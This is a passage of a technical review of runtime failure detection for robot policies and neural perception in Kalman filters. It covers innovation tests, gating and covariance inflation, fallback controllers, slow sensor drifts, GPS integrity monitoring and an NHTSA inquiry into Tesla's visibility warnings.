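*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, the method that PATCH's "FIPER-style" baseline imitates. FIPER also aims to ignore harmless novelty, but it does so by checking whether the policy's choice of action is uncertain.

One part of FIPER measures how unfamiliar the images are. It trains a network, using only images from successful runs, to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The trained network copies the outputs less accurately for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. The other part samples many action chunks for the same image and computes their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Variance would be misleading because if a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, its sampled actions vary widely even when the policy is sure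 of both routes. These actions fall into two tight groups, so their entropy is low. FIPER sums each score over a recent window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

Across five simulated and real tasks, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of four earlier methods had 0.69. FIPER's most effective setting detected 91 percent of failures but also flagged 35 percent of successful runs. Raising an alarm when either of its two scores was high would have flagged 95 percent of successful runs.

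Römer and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of a false alarm during a successful run in familiar conditions, but the proof doesn't cover that setting. A version that the proof does cover detected 72 percent of failures, and its alarms came later. It also flagged 16 percent of successful runs, while the limits it was set for averaged 5.5 percent. One likely reason for the excess is that the test included successful runs with altered objects and positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs for training and calibration, which the proof doesn't strictly allow.

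*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan et al., 2026) points out that the entropy score can't run on the usual version of the policy type that PATCH also uses, because that version produces only one action chunk per image. PATCH's FIPER-style baseline also merges the two signals into one score, while FIPER applies a separate threshold to each. The comparison therefore shows little about how PATCH would perform against FIPER itself.

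Zheng and colleagues' own monitor scores each new action chunk by its mean squared difference from the plan made one step earlier, over the period that both cover. This score resembles an innovation more than FIPER's scores do, because it compares an earlier prediction with a later one. But both predictions come from the same policy, and no measurement enters the comparison directly, so a policy that is consistently wrong gets a low score. Zheng and colleagues observe that after a mistake, policies often continue with consistent actions while making no progress.

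Such failures must have been uncommon in the tests. On six real tasks, the monitor's balanced accuracy averaged 0.95, compared with 0.78 for FAIL-Detect, an earlier method based on unfamiliar inputs. The monitor did worst on towel folding, where it caught only half the failures, because the policy often revises its plan for soft cloth even when nothing is wrong. Another monitor, which measured the distance between image latents and familiar ones, flagged an average of 65 percent of successful runs, so harmless visual change is a serious problem in practice.

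The researchers set the threshold using single frames from ten successful runs, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame. Raising that rate to 5 percent reduced balanced accuracy to 0.51, hardly better than chance, because the monitor then flagged harmless changes of plan between subtasks.

After an alarm, Rewind-IL returns the arm to an earlier position that a vision-language model chose from the demonstrations. In tests with deliberate disturbances, this raised task success from 18 to 77 percent. Success was still 68 percent when FAIL-Detect replaced Rewind-IL's own monitor, so most of the benefit came from the recovery method.

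*SAFE* (2025) predicts failures of vision-language-action models, which control a robot according to written instructions. It trains a small network on both failed and successful runs to estimate from the model's internal features whether the current run will fail. Vision-language-action models may receive instructions for tasks they have never performed, so a monitor that treats novelty as failure would raise constant alarms.

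On simulated tasks absent from its training, SAFE gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the best alternative. On familiar tasks, SAFE's figure was 81 percent. This suggests that different tasks share some signs of failure. But SAFE needs examples of failure, which may be expensive or dangerous to collect. Its thresholds come from successful runs on familiar tasks, so its guarantee on false alarms doesn't extend to new tasks.

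The version of SAFE that reached 78 percent adds up its outputs over time. Römer and colleagues found that accumulated scores can detect failures largely because failed runs last longer, which makes the alarms late. A second version, which doesn't add up its outputs, reached 77 percent, so run length probably isn't the main explanation for SAFE's results.

### An innovation-like score for reasoning systems

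*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) applies the vocabulary of innovations to software agents that answer questions in several steps using a search tool. The agent in the study keeps a vector that represents its current understanding of the question. At each step it retrieves a passage, and a language model converts the passage into another vector. The "innovation" ν is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is zero when they point the same way. The monitor averages ν²/S over three steps and raises an alarm when the average exceeds the 95th percentile of normal values.

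The experiment used 120 episodes of 30 steps, with questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset whose questions require facts from more than one text. From step 5 onwards, the search tool received a query for a different question, so it returned real, readable passages that were irrelevant. The monitor detected the problem in 79 percent of episodes, after about eight steps on average. The agent returned to normal scores in only 3 percent of those episodes.

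An agent without recovery measures triggered the detector in only 7 percent of episodes. It absorbed the irrelevant passages into its representation of the question, so the passages soon matched its predictions and the score fell, even as the agent drifted far from the original question. The retuned filter in the corridor example failed in the same way. However, recovery can't explain why the other agent had so many more first alarms, because in the published algorithm it begins only after an alarm. Or's paper also gives no false-alarm rate for undisturbed episodes. If the 95th percentile refers to single three-step windows, a normal episode with 28 such windows would exceed it 1.4 times on average, and some of the detections could be due to chance.

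The method only slightly resembles a Kalman filter mathematically. Unlike a true innovation, which has a sign and averages zero, its score is never negative and has no reason to be white. The agent's current state is also used directly as its prediction of the next passage, although several different passages might be useful at any point. Most importantly, S is a single constant from normal episodes rather than a forecast for each step. Dividing by it scales the scores and their percentile threshold equally, so the alarms don't change. In the paper, Or calls the Kalman formulation a conceptual abstraction and doesn't claim that it is a probabilistic model of reasoning.

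## What the system does after an alarm, and how that alters the test

After an alarm, a system can reject the measurement, give it less weight, retune the filter, keep a larger distance from hazards, or stop relying on the network. Rejection, reweighting and retuning all change the filter, so they also change the innovations the monitor tests next, or the S it compares them with.

### Rejecting the measurement

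When the filter rejects a measurement, it has only its prediction to use. This works for isolated errors, such as a reflection that corrupts the network's output for a single frame, but less well for lasting errors, because P grows by Q at every skipped step, which widens the gate.

Suppose the robot's knocked lens makes every distance 6 metres too long. Ignoring noise, a 1 percent gate rejects seven measurements in a row, which keeps the error out of the estimate for 0.7 seconds. By then S has grown from 2 to 5.5, so the eighth measurement has an NIS of 6.5 and passes. The gain is now 0.82, so the estimate jumps by 4.9 metres, and the innovations after that look normal.

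Rejection also shrinks the innovations that remain. For a correct filter, Or shows that their covariance falls from S to γS, where γ is the mean NIS of accepted measurements divided by the number of components. With two components and a gate that accepts a share p of good measurements,

γ = 1 + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) / p

A 95 percent gate gives γ = 0.84, so the mean NIS falls from 2 to 1.685. A 99 percent gate lowers it only to 1.907. The effect is stronger for the robot's single distance, where a 95 percent gate lowers the mean from 1 to 0.76. Dividing each accepted NIS by γ restores the mean it would have without the gate.

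When a network finds several candidate objects in an image, a tracker often takes the one nearest to its prediction, which shrinks the innovations further. If every candidate were an independent, valid measurement of the target, the mean NIS of the chosen one would be 0.91 with two candidates inside a 95 percent gate and 0.19 with ten. In practice most candidates would be other objects, scattered more widely, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

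This bias matters when a filter uses the accepted innovations to tune itself. Or simulated a target moving at nearly constant velocity, with 1,200 runs of 120 steps and a 95 percent gate. The filters started with the correct noise settings, and two of them then adjusted the measurement noise to bring the mean NIS to 2:

| Filter | Final noise level (true = 1) | Measurements used | Position error | Normalised squared state error (ideal = 4) |
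|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, no tuning | 1 | 100% | 3.28 | 3.97 |
| Gate, no tuning | 1 | 93.6% | 5.44 | 4.48 |
| Gate, uncorrected tuning | 0.80 | 91.0% | 4.89 | 4.96 |
| Gate, tuning corrected by γ | 1.04 | 93.9% | 4.14 | 4.40 |

Without the correction, tuning reinforces itself because a lower noise setting reduces S, which narrows the gate and rejects more good measurements. The correction clearly made the filter less overconfident, but the position errors vary too much between runs to say that it made the estimates more accurate.

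The gate did more damage than the tuning. A 95 percent gate should reject 5 percent of good measurements, but this one rejected 6.4 percent, and the average position error rose by two thirds. The robot example suggests why. Good measurements that fail the gate tend to arrive when the prediction is poor. After such a rejection, the variance of the prediction error is 3.3 on average, but the filter still computes it as 1, so the next good measurement has about a 16 percent chance of failing too, instead of 5 percent. A few unlucky runs can lose the target this way, which would explain why the average error was so uncertain (5.44 ± 1.14).

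The correction factor also can't recover evidence that the gate has removed. In the fog, the robot's mean NIS is 3. With a 95 percent gate, the accepted measurements have a mean NIS of only about 1.1, and dividing by γ raises it to 1.4. Comparing the uncorrected mean with the textbook value of 1 would barely reveal the fog. Counting rejections would reveal it, because the rejection rate rises from about 5 to 26 percent.

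### Inflating the covariance

Instead of discarding a suspicious measurement, the filter can assume that it is noisier than usual. In their spacecraft tracker, Francesch Huc and D'Amico do this for the network's estimates of motion between consecutive images, by multiplying R by

max(1, NIS / limit)

The limit is the 99 percent point of the chi-square distribution, which for the robot is 6.63. An innovation of 6 metres has an NIS of 18, so R rises from 1 to 2.7 and the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The table shows how far the robot's estimate moves under each response:

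| Innovation | No response | Rejection | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 3.5 m | 1.75 m | 1.75 m | 1.75 m |
| 6 m | 3.0 m | 0 | 1.6 m |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | 0.6 m |

Under this rule, a single measurement can move the settled filter by at most 1.8 metres. Unlike a gate, the rule has no threshold above which it ignores an innovation entirely. It suits a network whose errors are sometimes large but still carry information. But it gives less protection against a lasting error. With the knocked lens, the filter absorbs most of the 6-metre bias in two updates, and the third measurement already has an ordinary NIS of 2.4.

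Other designs use simpler rules. *NDKF* (Farzan and Parisi, 2025) describes a network of sensors, each with a learned measurement model. If the NIS exceeds its limit, a sensor either skips the update or multiplies R by a fixed factor. Farzan and Parisi didn't test this rule, and they leave outliers and distribution shift to future work. *Resilient Navigation for Autonomous Farm Robots by Leveraging Jerk-Augmented Models* (2026) adds a term to the innovation covariance as soon as one squared residual crosses a threshold. The design omits averaging over time so that the filter responds quickly to a sudden disturbance.

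The filter can also inflate P, which has the opposite effect to inflating R. *Uncertainty-Guided Live Measurement Sequencing for Fast SAR ADC Linearity Testing* (2025) uses a Kalman filter to test analog-to-digital converters. When the NIS is too high, the method enlarges the state covariance, so the next few measurements count for more and the filter doesn't settle on a wrong answer too early. *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes both kinds of inflation as common ways to handle outliers. The filter should inflate R if the network made an error and P if the obstacle really moved. A single NIS can't distinguish the two cases, and the wrong choice makes the estimate worse than no response at all.

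A filter can also inflate its covariance without an alarm. Francesch Huc and D'Amico also multiply the covariance of the relative orbit by 1.006 at every step, because their correlated measurement errors would otherwise make the filter overconfident. Removing this factor hardly changed the median orbit error but raised the normalised squared error from 2.1 to 6.6, where 1 is ideal. A constant factor does less harm to monitoring than a rule triggered by the NIS, since it doesn't depend on the innovation under test.

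A monitor loses most of its range if it computes the NIS after the filter has inflated R in response to the NIS. For the robot, a 20-metre innovation has an NIS of 200 before inflation and 12.8 after it, and the NIS after inflation cannot exceed 13.3, however large the innovation.

### Retuning the noise settings

Retuning changes the filter's settings for all later measurements. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (Orimogunje, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a system that locates pedestrians and vehicles from radio signals. The filter averages the NIS over a window and, when the average drifts from its expected value, multiplies both Q and R by a factor between 0.5 and 2. It also has a 99 percent gate. The full system reduced errors by roughly 30 to 60 percent on simulated data, but it also switches between two types of filter and smooths the results afterwards, so this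 figure doesn't show how much the rescaling helped.

Retuning suits a lasting change in the noise level. In the fog, a rule of this kind could double Q and R after one window and multiply them by 1.5 after the next. S would then be 6, the mean NIS would return to 1 and the alarm would stop. The filter's computed error variance would also be correct, at 1.5. But scaling Q and R together leaves the gain at 0.5, and the best gain in the fog is 0.30. Estimating Q and R separately, as Mehra's method does, could reduce the error variance to about 1.2.

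The same rule is harmful when the cause isn't noise. If the robot approaches the obstacle at one metre per step, the predictions lag by two metres and the mean NIS is again 3. Tripling Q and R brings it back to 1, but the lag remains. A test of the innovations' mean or autocorrelation would still detect the lag, because scaling Q and R together changes S but not the innovations. Retuning Q and R separately can keep those tests from raising an alarm too, as it did in the corridor where the network's errors persisted from frame to frame. CASA-KalmanNet has a similar risk, because it retrains its gain network to make the innovations smaller.

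Combining retuning with a gate needs care, because an average that included only accepted measurements would slowly shrink the robot's S even with nothing wrong. With a 99 percent gate, S would settle about 10 percent too low, which is tolerable. With a 95 percent gate, it would settle at about half the correct value, and the gate would then reject roughly 18 percent of good measurements. Orimogunje and colleagues don't specify whether their average includes rejected measurements.

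### What the monitor should read

Rejection, inflation and retuning can all make the innovations look normal again while the shift persists. The monitor should therefore read each innovation before the gate acts on it, and compare it with an innovation covariance S computed from the original noise settings.

The simpler way is to record the working filter's innovations before any response is applied. A single bad frame then has little effect, because the filter rejects it and the next prediction stays good. But later predictions still depend on past rejections and the current gain, so the test statistic only approximately follows a chi-square distribution, even in normal operation. The threshold should therefore come from nominal data recorded with all responses switched on.

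Alternatively, an ordinary Kalman filter can run alongside purely as a monitor, as with KalmanNet. If it has fixed settings and no gate, the system's response to an alarm cannot mask a shift, but every outlier affects the filter's estimate. An isolated error of 20 metres produces successive innovations of 20, −10, −5 and −2.5 metres, so one bad frame can trigger a test that sums the NIS over a window. Capping each frame's contribution to the sum reduces this problem but makes the test less sensitive.

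The system should also log every rejection and rescaling, together with the NIS before the response and the settings before and after it. A rising rejection rate is itself evidence of a shift, and so is an R that has gradually grown to three times its original value. Without the log, an engineer who sees only the adjusted NIS might conclude that the filter had been healthy.

### Widening the safety margin

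A robot can also leave the Kalman filter unchanged and act more cautiously. When the input looks unfamiliar, *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) makes the controller allow for a larger perception error. The method builds on control barrier functions, which assign each state a number that is positive where the robot is safe. A safety filter checks every command from the main controller and replaces any that would let this number fall too quickly with the closest command that wouldn't.

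The robot knows its state only through a neural network, so the check has to allow for the network's error. An earlier method allowed for a fixed maximum error, which an unfamiliar input can easily exceed. ATOM-CBF makes the allowance proportional to an uncertainty score for the current input:

1. On familiar data with known true states, divide the network's error by the uncertainty score for each example.
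2. Discard examples with unusual scores, and keep the largest remaining ratio.
3. During operation, multiply this ratio by the score of each new input to get the margin.

Yun and Azizan tried two uncertainty scores. The first measures how much the outputs of an ensemble of five networks, trained from different starting points, disagree. The second, SCOD, needs only one network and measures how much its response to the input differs from its response to the training data.

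Their main test was a simulated small racing car with a laser scanner, which had to drive around an obstacle to a goal. The network had learned from circles with a radius of at most half a metre, and the test used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. Each row covers 1,000 runs:

| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
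| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The SCOD and ensemble versions both prevented every collision, but the ensemble made the car too cautious to be useful. On familiar data, their distance margins were similar, about 16 centimetres with SCOD and 18 with the ensemble. On the new shapes, the average SCOD score rose by a factor of about 2.5, while the ensemble's scores often rose tenfold or more. The ensemble was slightly better at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but it gave the worse controller because a margin's usefulness depends on how closely the score follows the size of the error.

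In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera faced a cube in a washed-out scene that imitated dense fog. Its network had learned from spheres in clear scenes. The main controller steered the robot towards a collision. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with no allowance for error, and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF. There was no goal to reach, so a robot that stood still would have scored as well as one using ATOM-CBF.

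The margins were often too small, even though there were no collisions. With SCOD, the true distance lay within the margin at only 21 percent of time steps, and the true angle at 54 percent. The lack of collisions therefore can't be explained by the margin being a valid bound, and Yun and Azizan don't claim a formal guarantee for unfamiliar inputs. The method is also sensitive to the rule for discarding examples. When they kept nearly all examples, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96 to 28 percent. They measured this on the unfamiliar shapes, but a designer who doesn't know what shift is coming can't run that test.

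The safety filter changes only the commands, so the monitor's innovations keep their meaning. But the robot may take a different route and see different images, and if it gets stuck, it sees almost the same image over and over.

### Handing over to a fallback

The most severe response is to stop using the network and switch to a fallback, such as braking or landing. It is tempting to assume that the fallback is always safe, but a drone that lands as soon as its camera fails may come down on a road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, set out what a safe fallback needs:

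- a **recovery set**, meaning a set of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely without the network, such as standing on a field with the motors off;
- sensors that still work when the network fails, such as a drone's own measurements of tilt and speed;
- a plan, ready at every moment, for reaching the recovery set with only those sensors.

Their controller computes two plans at each step, one towards the goal and one into the recovery set, and requires both to begin with the same action. If an alarm comes at the next step, the robot has already begun a valid fallback plan. When no such plan exists, the controller changes what the robot does even without an alarm. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It slowed down on the near side until it found a plan that could reach the far side. A drone that planned its landing only after the camera had failed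 came down on the road.

That simulation used a perfect monitor. The safety proof requires the alarm to come by the first step at which the network's error leaves its allowed range. A test that accumulates evidence can't meet this requirement unless the plan also allows for the larger errors during the detection delay.

The permitted delay therefore limits the choice of detector. Suppose the robot drives at one metre per second, needs half a metre to brake, and enters the fog 3 metres from an obstacle. The alarm has to come within 2.5 seconds, or 25 frames. The CUSUM with one false alarm per 100,000 frames needs 26 on average, so it would be too late roughly half the time. Turning the formula for its delay around gives

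average run length ≈ exp(D × delay)

With D = 0.45 per frame, as in the fog, the options are:

| Mean detection delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 10 frames | 9 seconds |
| 15 frames | 1.4 minutes |
| 20 frames | 14 minutes |
| 25 frames | 2.2 hours |
| 30 frames | 21 hours |

Individual delays vary around the mean, so the designer should choose a mean well below the limit. But even with a mean of 15 frames, false alarms would stop the robot every minute and a half. Driving more slowly is better. At half the speed, the braking distance falls to a quarter, and the robot has 57 frames before it must brake. A sensible design would therefore use a low threshold for slowing down, which does little harm when the alarm is false, and a higher one for the full fallback.

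Sinha and colleagues avoid accumulation by using a monitor that decides from the anomaly score at a single step. They collect runs in the new conditions, record the score at the first fault in each run, and set the threshold so that the monitor would miss few of these faults. To limit missed faults to 5 percent, they need at least 20 runs that contain a fault. This works for shifts that engineers can anticipate, such as rain on a runway, but doesn't cover conditions missing from the calibration runs.

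For a robot that can fall over, the deadline depends on its current state. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate whether a given balancing controller can still bring a humanoid robot to a stable stand within 3 seconds. The monitor hands over to that controller when recovery starts to look doubtful or the state is too unfamiliar to judge. During training, a second controller pushes the simulated robot into unfamiliar states and the balancing controller tries to recover, so the network can learn where recovery fails. Such a monitor could provide the deadline for an innovation test, but it can't replace the test because it needs a reasonably accurate estimate of the robot's state.

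A fallback also changes the monitor's data. Once the robot has stopped, the network's errors barely change, so the innovations shrink. If a low NIS alone cleared the alarm, the robot would set off again into the same fog. PATCH avoids this by checking that the arm's path is clear before the task resumes, while the controller of Sinha and colleagues keeps the robot in the recovery set until the end of the run. They also keep the fallback controller switched on during calibration runs, because a threshold calibrated under one controller may not hold under another that takes the robot to different places. In those runs, they use the true state to decide when to trigger the fallback.

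## Shifts that leave the innovations looking normal

Suppose the network's distance estimate jumps by 3 metres and stays there. The obstacle may have moved away, or something may have knocked the lens. The measurements are the same either way, so no test based only on them can distinguish the two causes. The filter's model has no term for a lasting sensor error, so the filter treats the jump as movement. A sensor error leaves the innovations looking normal if it resembles movement that is likely under the filter's model.

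The equations show this directly. Suppose that the network's extra error at each step equals Hδ(t), where δ follows the motion model apart from a small remainder d:

δ(t+1) = F δ(t) + d(t)

The measurement is then z = H(x + δ) + v, which is what a healthy sensor would output if the true state were x + δ. The only evidence of a fault is the remainder d, which the filter compares with the process noise Q. For the robot, F is 1, so a constant error leaves no remainder after the initial jump. An error that grows by 0.1 metres per frame leaves a remainder of 0.1 metres, which is small compared with the 0.7 metres the obstacle typically moves in one frame.

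Engineers can look for such blind spots before deployment. Gustafsson builds residuals that don't depend on the system's starting state, because that state is usually unknown. A fault that has the same effect as a different starting state therefore doesn't change the residuals. His simulated motor has sensors for angle and speed. A constant offset in the speed sensor is detectable, because a motor that really turned faster would also reach a different angle. By the same equations, a constant offset in the angle sensor would be undetectable, because the motor could simply have started at another angle. His method also calculates how likely each fault is to be mistaken for normal operation or for another fault.

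### Biases and slow drifts

After the 3-metre jump, the robot's filter closes half of the remaining gap at every frame:

| Frame after the jump | Mean innovation | Mean error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 m | 1.50 m |
| 2 | 1.50 m | 2.25 m |
| 3 | 0.75 m | 2.63 m |
| 4 | 0.38 m | 2.81 m |
| 5 | 0.19 m | 2.91 m |

Within half a second, the innovations look normal and the estimate is wrong by almost the full bias. Even for a test designed for this pattern, a bias of b metres adds only b²/3 on average on the CUSUM's scale, so the jump would have to be nearly 6 metres to reach the threshold of 11.5.

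A slow drift does keep producing evidence, but very little per frame. If the network's error grows by 0.1 metres per frame, the mean innovation settles at 0.2 metres, compared with a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. The mean NIS rises from 1 to 1.02, and the correlation between innovations from 0 to about 0.02. For a shift of μ in the mean, the evidence per frame is D = μ²/(2S), which is 0.01 for this drift. The delay formula then gives these approximate results for a CUSUM designed for each drift:

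| Drift per frame | Mean innovation | Frames until the alarm | Error of the estimate at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 m | 12 | 12 m |
| 0.5 m | 1 m | 46 | 23 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 1,150 | 115 m |

Slower drifts produce larger errors by the time the alarm sounds. The formula is pessimistic for very small shifts, because the guaranteed threshold is higher than necessary. Even with a threshold tuned in simulation to give one false alarm per 100,000 frames, the slowest drift would take about 600 frames to detect. By then the estimate would be off by about 60 metres, so the alarm would be useless for avoiding a collision.

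The robot's movement can hide a drift completely. If the robot approaches a wall at 0.1 metres per frame while the network's error grows by 0.1 metres per frame, the estimated distance stays constant, so the innovations average zero. With a healthy network they would average −0.2 metres, because the filter would lag behind the approach.

**An independent sensor** can narrow the range of plausible movements. Suppose the obstacle stands still and wheel sensors measure the robot's own motion. The filter can then use a process variance of 0.005 instead of 0.5. The gain falls to about 0.07, and the drift of 0.1 metres per frame now produces a mean innovation of about 1.5 metres. A CUSUM raises an alarm after about 30 frames, when the estimate is off by about 2 metres. But if the obstacle might be a person, the process variance has to stay high and most of this benefit disappears.

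A second distance sensor, such as a radar, works even if the obstacle moves. The monitor can subtract one reading from the other, which cancels the true distance. This difference doesn't depend on the filter, so a bias doesn't fade. If the radar is as noisy as the network, a test on the difference detects the 3-metre bias after about 5 frames, and a test matched to the slow drift detects the drift after about 25. With only two sensors, the monitor can't identify which one is wrong. A second camera in the same fog would be a poor choice, because both networks could make the same error.

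### Slow drift in satellite navigation

Aviation engineers have studied this problem for decades. Many aircraft combine GPS with an inertial system, which calculates position from measured accelerations and rotations. These position estimates are smooth but drift, so a Kalman filter corrects them using the GPS receiver's measured distance to each satellite. If one satellite's signal develops a slowly growing error, the filter can wrongly attribute it to inertial drift or aircraft movement.

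In *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, Lee and O'Laughlin simulated satellite errors that grew at rates between 0.1 and 2 metres per second. The filter averaged its measurements over 2.5 minutes before each update. The innovation soon grew well beyond its expected standard deviation when the error grew at 2 metres per second, but stayed within about one or two standard deviations at 0.2 metres per second or less.

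Two remedies were compared. The first averages the signed innovations over windows of 10 and 30 minutes, so that random errors cancel and a steady bias remains. The second, solution separation, runs one filter with all the satellites and several others that each leave out one satellite. If one satellite's measurements drift, the estimate from the filter that excludes it gradually diverges from the full filter's estimate.

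In the main simulations, both methods took about the same time:

| Growth of the error | Time to detection | Error in the satellite's distance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | about 25 minutes | about 150 m |
| 0.5 m/s | about 10 minutes | about 300 m |
| 2 m/s | about 5 minutes | about 600 m |

The last column is the growth rate multiplied by the detection time. Unlike in the robot example, the slowest drift had done the least damage when the alarm came, probably because the inertial system limits which movements are plausible. These runs had no random measurement noise, so real detection times would vary.

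Both remedies need enough satellites. When only three healthy ones remained, solution separation took 32.5 minutes to detect an error growing at 0.5 metres per second, and averaging took 40 minutes, instead of about 10. Solution separation has a mathematical guarantee on missed faults, but the guarantee requires large protection levels. After it excluded the satellite with the slowest drift, its protection level grew to 1,700 metres, three times the limit for the type of approach in the study. The aircraft could not have used the system for that approach for almost 45 minutes. Averaging kept the protection level near 400 metres, but Lee and O'Laughlin could not confirm that it would catch 99.9 percent of dangerous faults.

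A later thesis from Imperial College London, *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems*, also found that existing methods took too long to detect slowly growing errors. It proposes testing how fast the test statistic grows, and assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. This wouldn't help the robot much, because its mean innovation stops growing after a few frames.

Such faults occur in practice. Slides by Chronos Technology (2016) describe an atomic clock failure on a GPS satellite on 1 January 2004, which coincided with a major GPS failure in the network of the British telecoms company BT. Lee and O'Laughlin point out that a very slow error gives the ground stations that supervise GPS more time to find it first. But the ground stations can take hours too. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports in its *ARAIM Performance Analysis Report* (2025) that the range error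 of satellite SVN63 exceeded 4.42 times its stated accuracy for about 180 minutes in early 2023, while the satellite's status remained "healthy". CGSIC's *GPS Constellation Change* (2023), a bulletin for civilian GPS users, records that the satellite was running on its last clock, which had behaved unpredictably at times since that January. These cases don't show how the innovations in any aircraft's filter responded.

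### Errors that all outputs share

Comparing several outputs from one image can reveal an error in one of them, but not an error that changes them all consistently. The standard example is scale. An object that is twice as large and twice as far away produces the same image, so a network has to infer distance from the typical sizes it has learned. If the robot moves to a building where all the doors and shelves are 20 percent smaller than those in the training data, the network may overestimate every distance by about 25 percent.

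The ratios between the distances would still be right, so the outputs would be fully consistent with one another. The innovations would be large for a few frames after the change, until each filter absorbed its share of the error, as it does with the bias from a knocked lens. Averaging over more objects wouldn't help, because the errors all have the same sign.

Driving can reveal the scale if another sensor measures how far the robot moves. Suppose the wheel sensors record 4 metres of driving towards a wall while the network's estimate of the distance to the wall falls by 5 metres. If the robot averages 20 frames before and after the drive, and the errors in those frames are independent, the discrepancy of 1 metre is about three times its standard error. Errors that persist across frames would make the comparison less certain. This check works only when the robot moves and the wall doesn't,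 and any scale error in the wheel sensors, such as one from worn tyres, affects the result. A marker of known size would work while the robot stands still, but only where someone has put one.

### Objects the network never detects

A filter computes an innovation only when it receives a measurement. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, no filter starts tracking them, so there are no innovations to test. The NIS for every other object can be normal.

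Losing an object after detecting it is slightly easier to notice. The filter keeps predicting but computes no new NIS, so the monitor also has to count missing measurements. If a network normally misses an object in 10 percent of frames, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in five given consecutive frames is 1 in 100,000. Misses usually cluster because consecutive images are similar, so the limit on consecutive misses has to be set from nominal data. Objects also disappear for ordinary reasons, such as when a person walks behind a pillar.

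To catch an object that the network never detects, the system needs a sensor that doesn't depend on the network. A laser scanner can detect that something is ahead without recognising what it is. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) discusses a drawback of this remedy. A simple laser can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which slowing slightly may be enough. A car that stopped for everything the laser detected would be much less useful.

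The system can also find missed detections by logging the distance at which it first detects each object. If a network usually detects people at 30 metres but first detects one standing in plain view at 8 metres, it missed that person in many earlier frames. The log would reveal a rise in such cases, but it can't protect the first person the network misses, and it leaves out anyone the network never detects.

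### The inquiry into Tesla's visibility warnings

Missed vehicles are central to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when poor visibility degraded the cameras' performance and to warn the driver.

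NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 and expanded it in March 2026, when it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or didn't warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, and its own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

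These documents don't identify the signals the software monitored. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, asks how the system identifies poor visibility, giving "confidence scores" and "sensor status monitoring" as possible examples, and which conditions it can't recognise. For two versions of the detector, it also requests the alarm threshold and the numbers of false alarms, missed cases, and training examples with fog, glare or dust. These questions suggest but don't establish that the detector is a classifier trained on labelled images rather than an innovation test.

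In the letter, NHTSA also asks about the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, specifically what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether those changes made the detector miss more real cases. It also asks about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's questions, including those on false alarms and driver alerts.

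The case is therefore evidence that degraded vision is hard to detect on real roads, but it doesn't show how well innovation tests would have done. If FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, a test on that vehicle's innovations would have had no data.

### Shifts that the reported covariance hides

A shift can also leave the innovations normal because the network correctly reports that it has become less accurate. If the robot's network reports its higher error variance in the fog, the filter uses R = 4 and settles at new values:

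| Quantity | Clear weather | Fog, correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reported variance, R | 1 | 4 |
| Innovation variance, S | 2 | 5.69 |
| Gain, K | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Mean NIS | 1 | 1 |
| Updated error variance, P⁺ | 0.5 | 1.19 |

The filter is working correctly. Its innovations are white and have the expected size, and it weights the network's estimates as well as it can. But the typical error of its distance estimate has grown from 0.7 to 1.1 metres. A controller that takes the filter's error covariance P⁺ into account can slow down or keep a larger distance, while one that uses only the estimate will drive as if the weather were clear.

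The simplest remedy is to monitor the reported variance, which jumps from 1 to 4 at the first foggy image. A monitor can also normalize the innovations by the clear-weather value of S, which gives a mean NIS of 2.8. A CUSUM designed for this change raises an alarm after about 29 frames. For safety, a limit on P⁺ is more useful than either, because it checks whether the estimate is still good enough for the task.

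Ordinary variation makes all these limits harder to set. A network may output a higher variance for every distant obstacle, so one threshold for all distances would either trigger constantly or miss fog at close range. The bigger weakness is that the network's variance has to rise when its estimates become less reliable. If it outputs a variance of 1 for an unfamiliar image and its error drifts slowly, both the variance and the innovations look normal.

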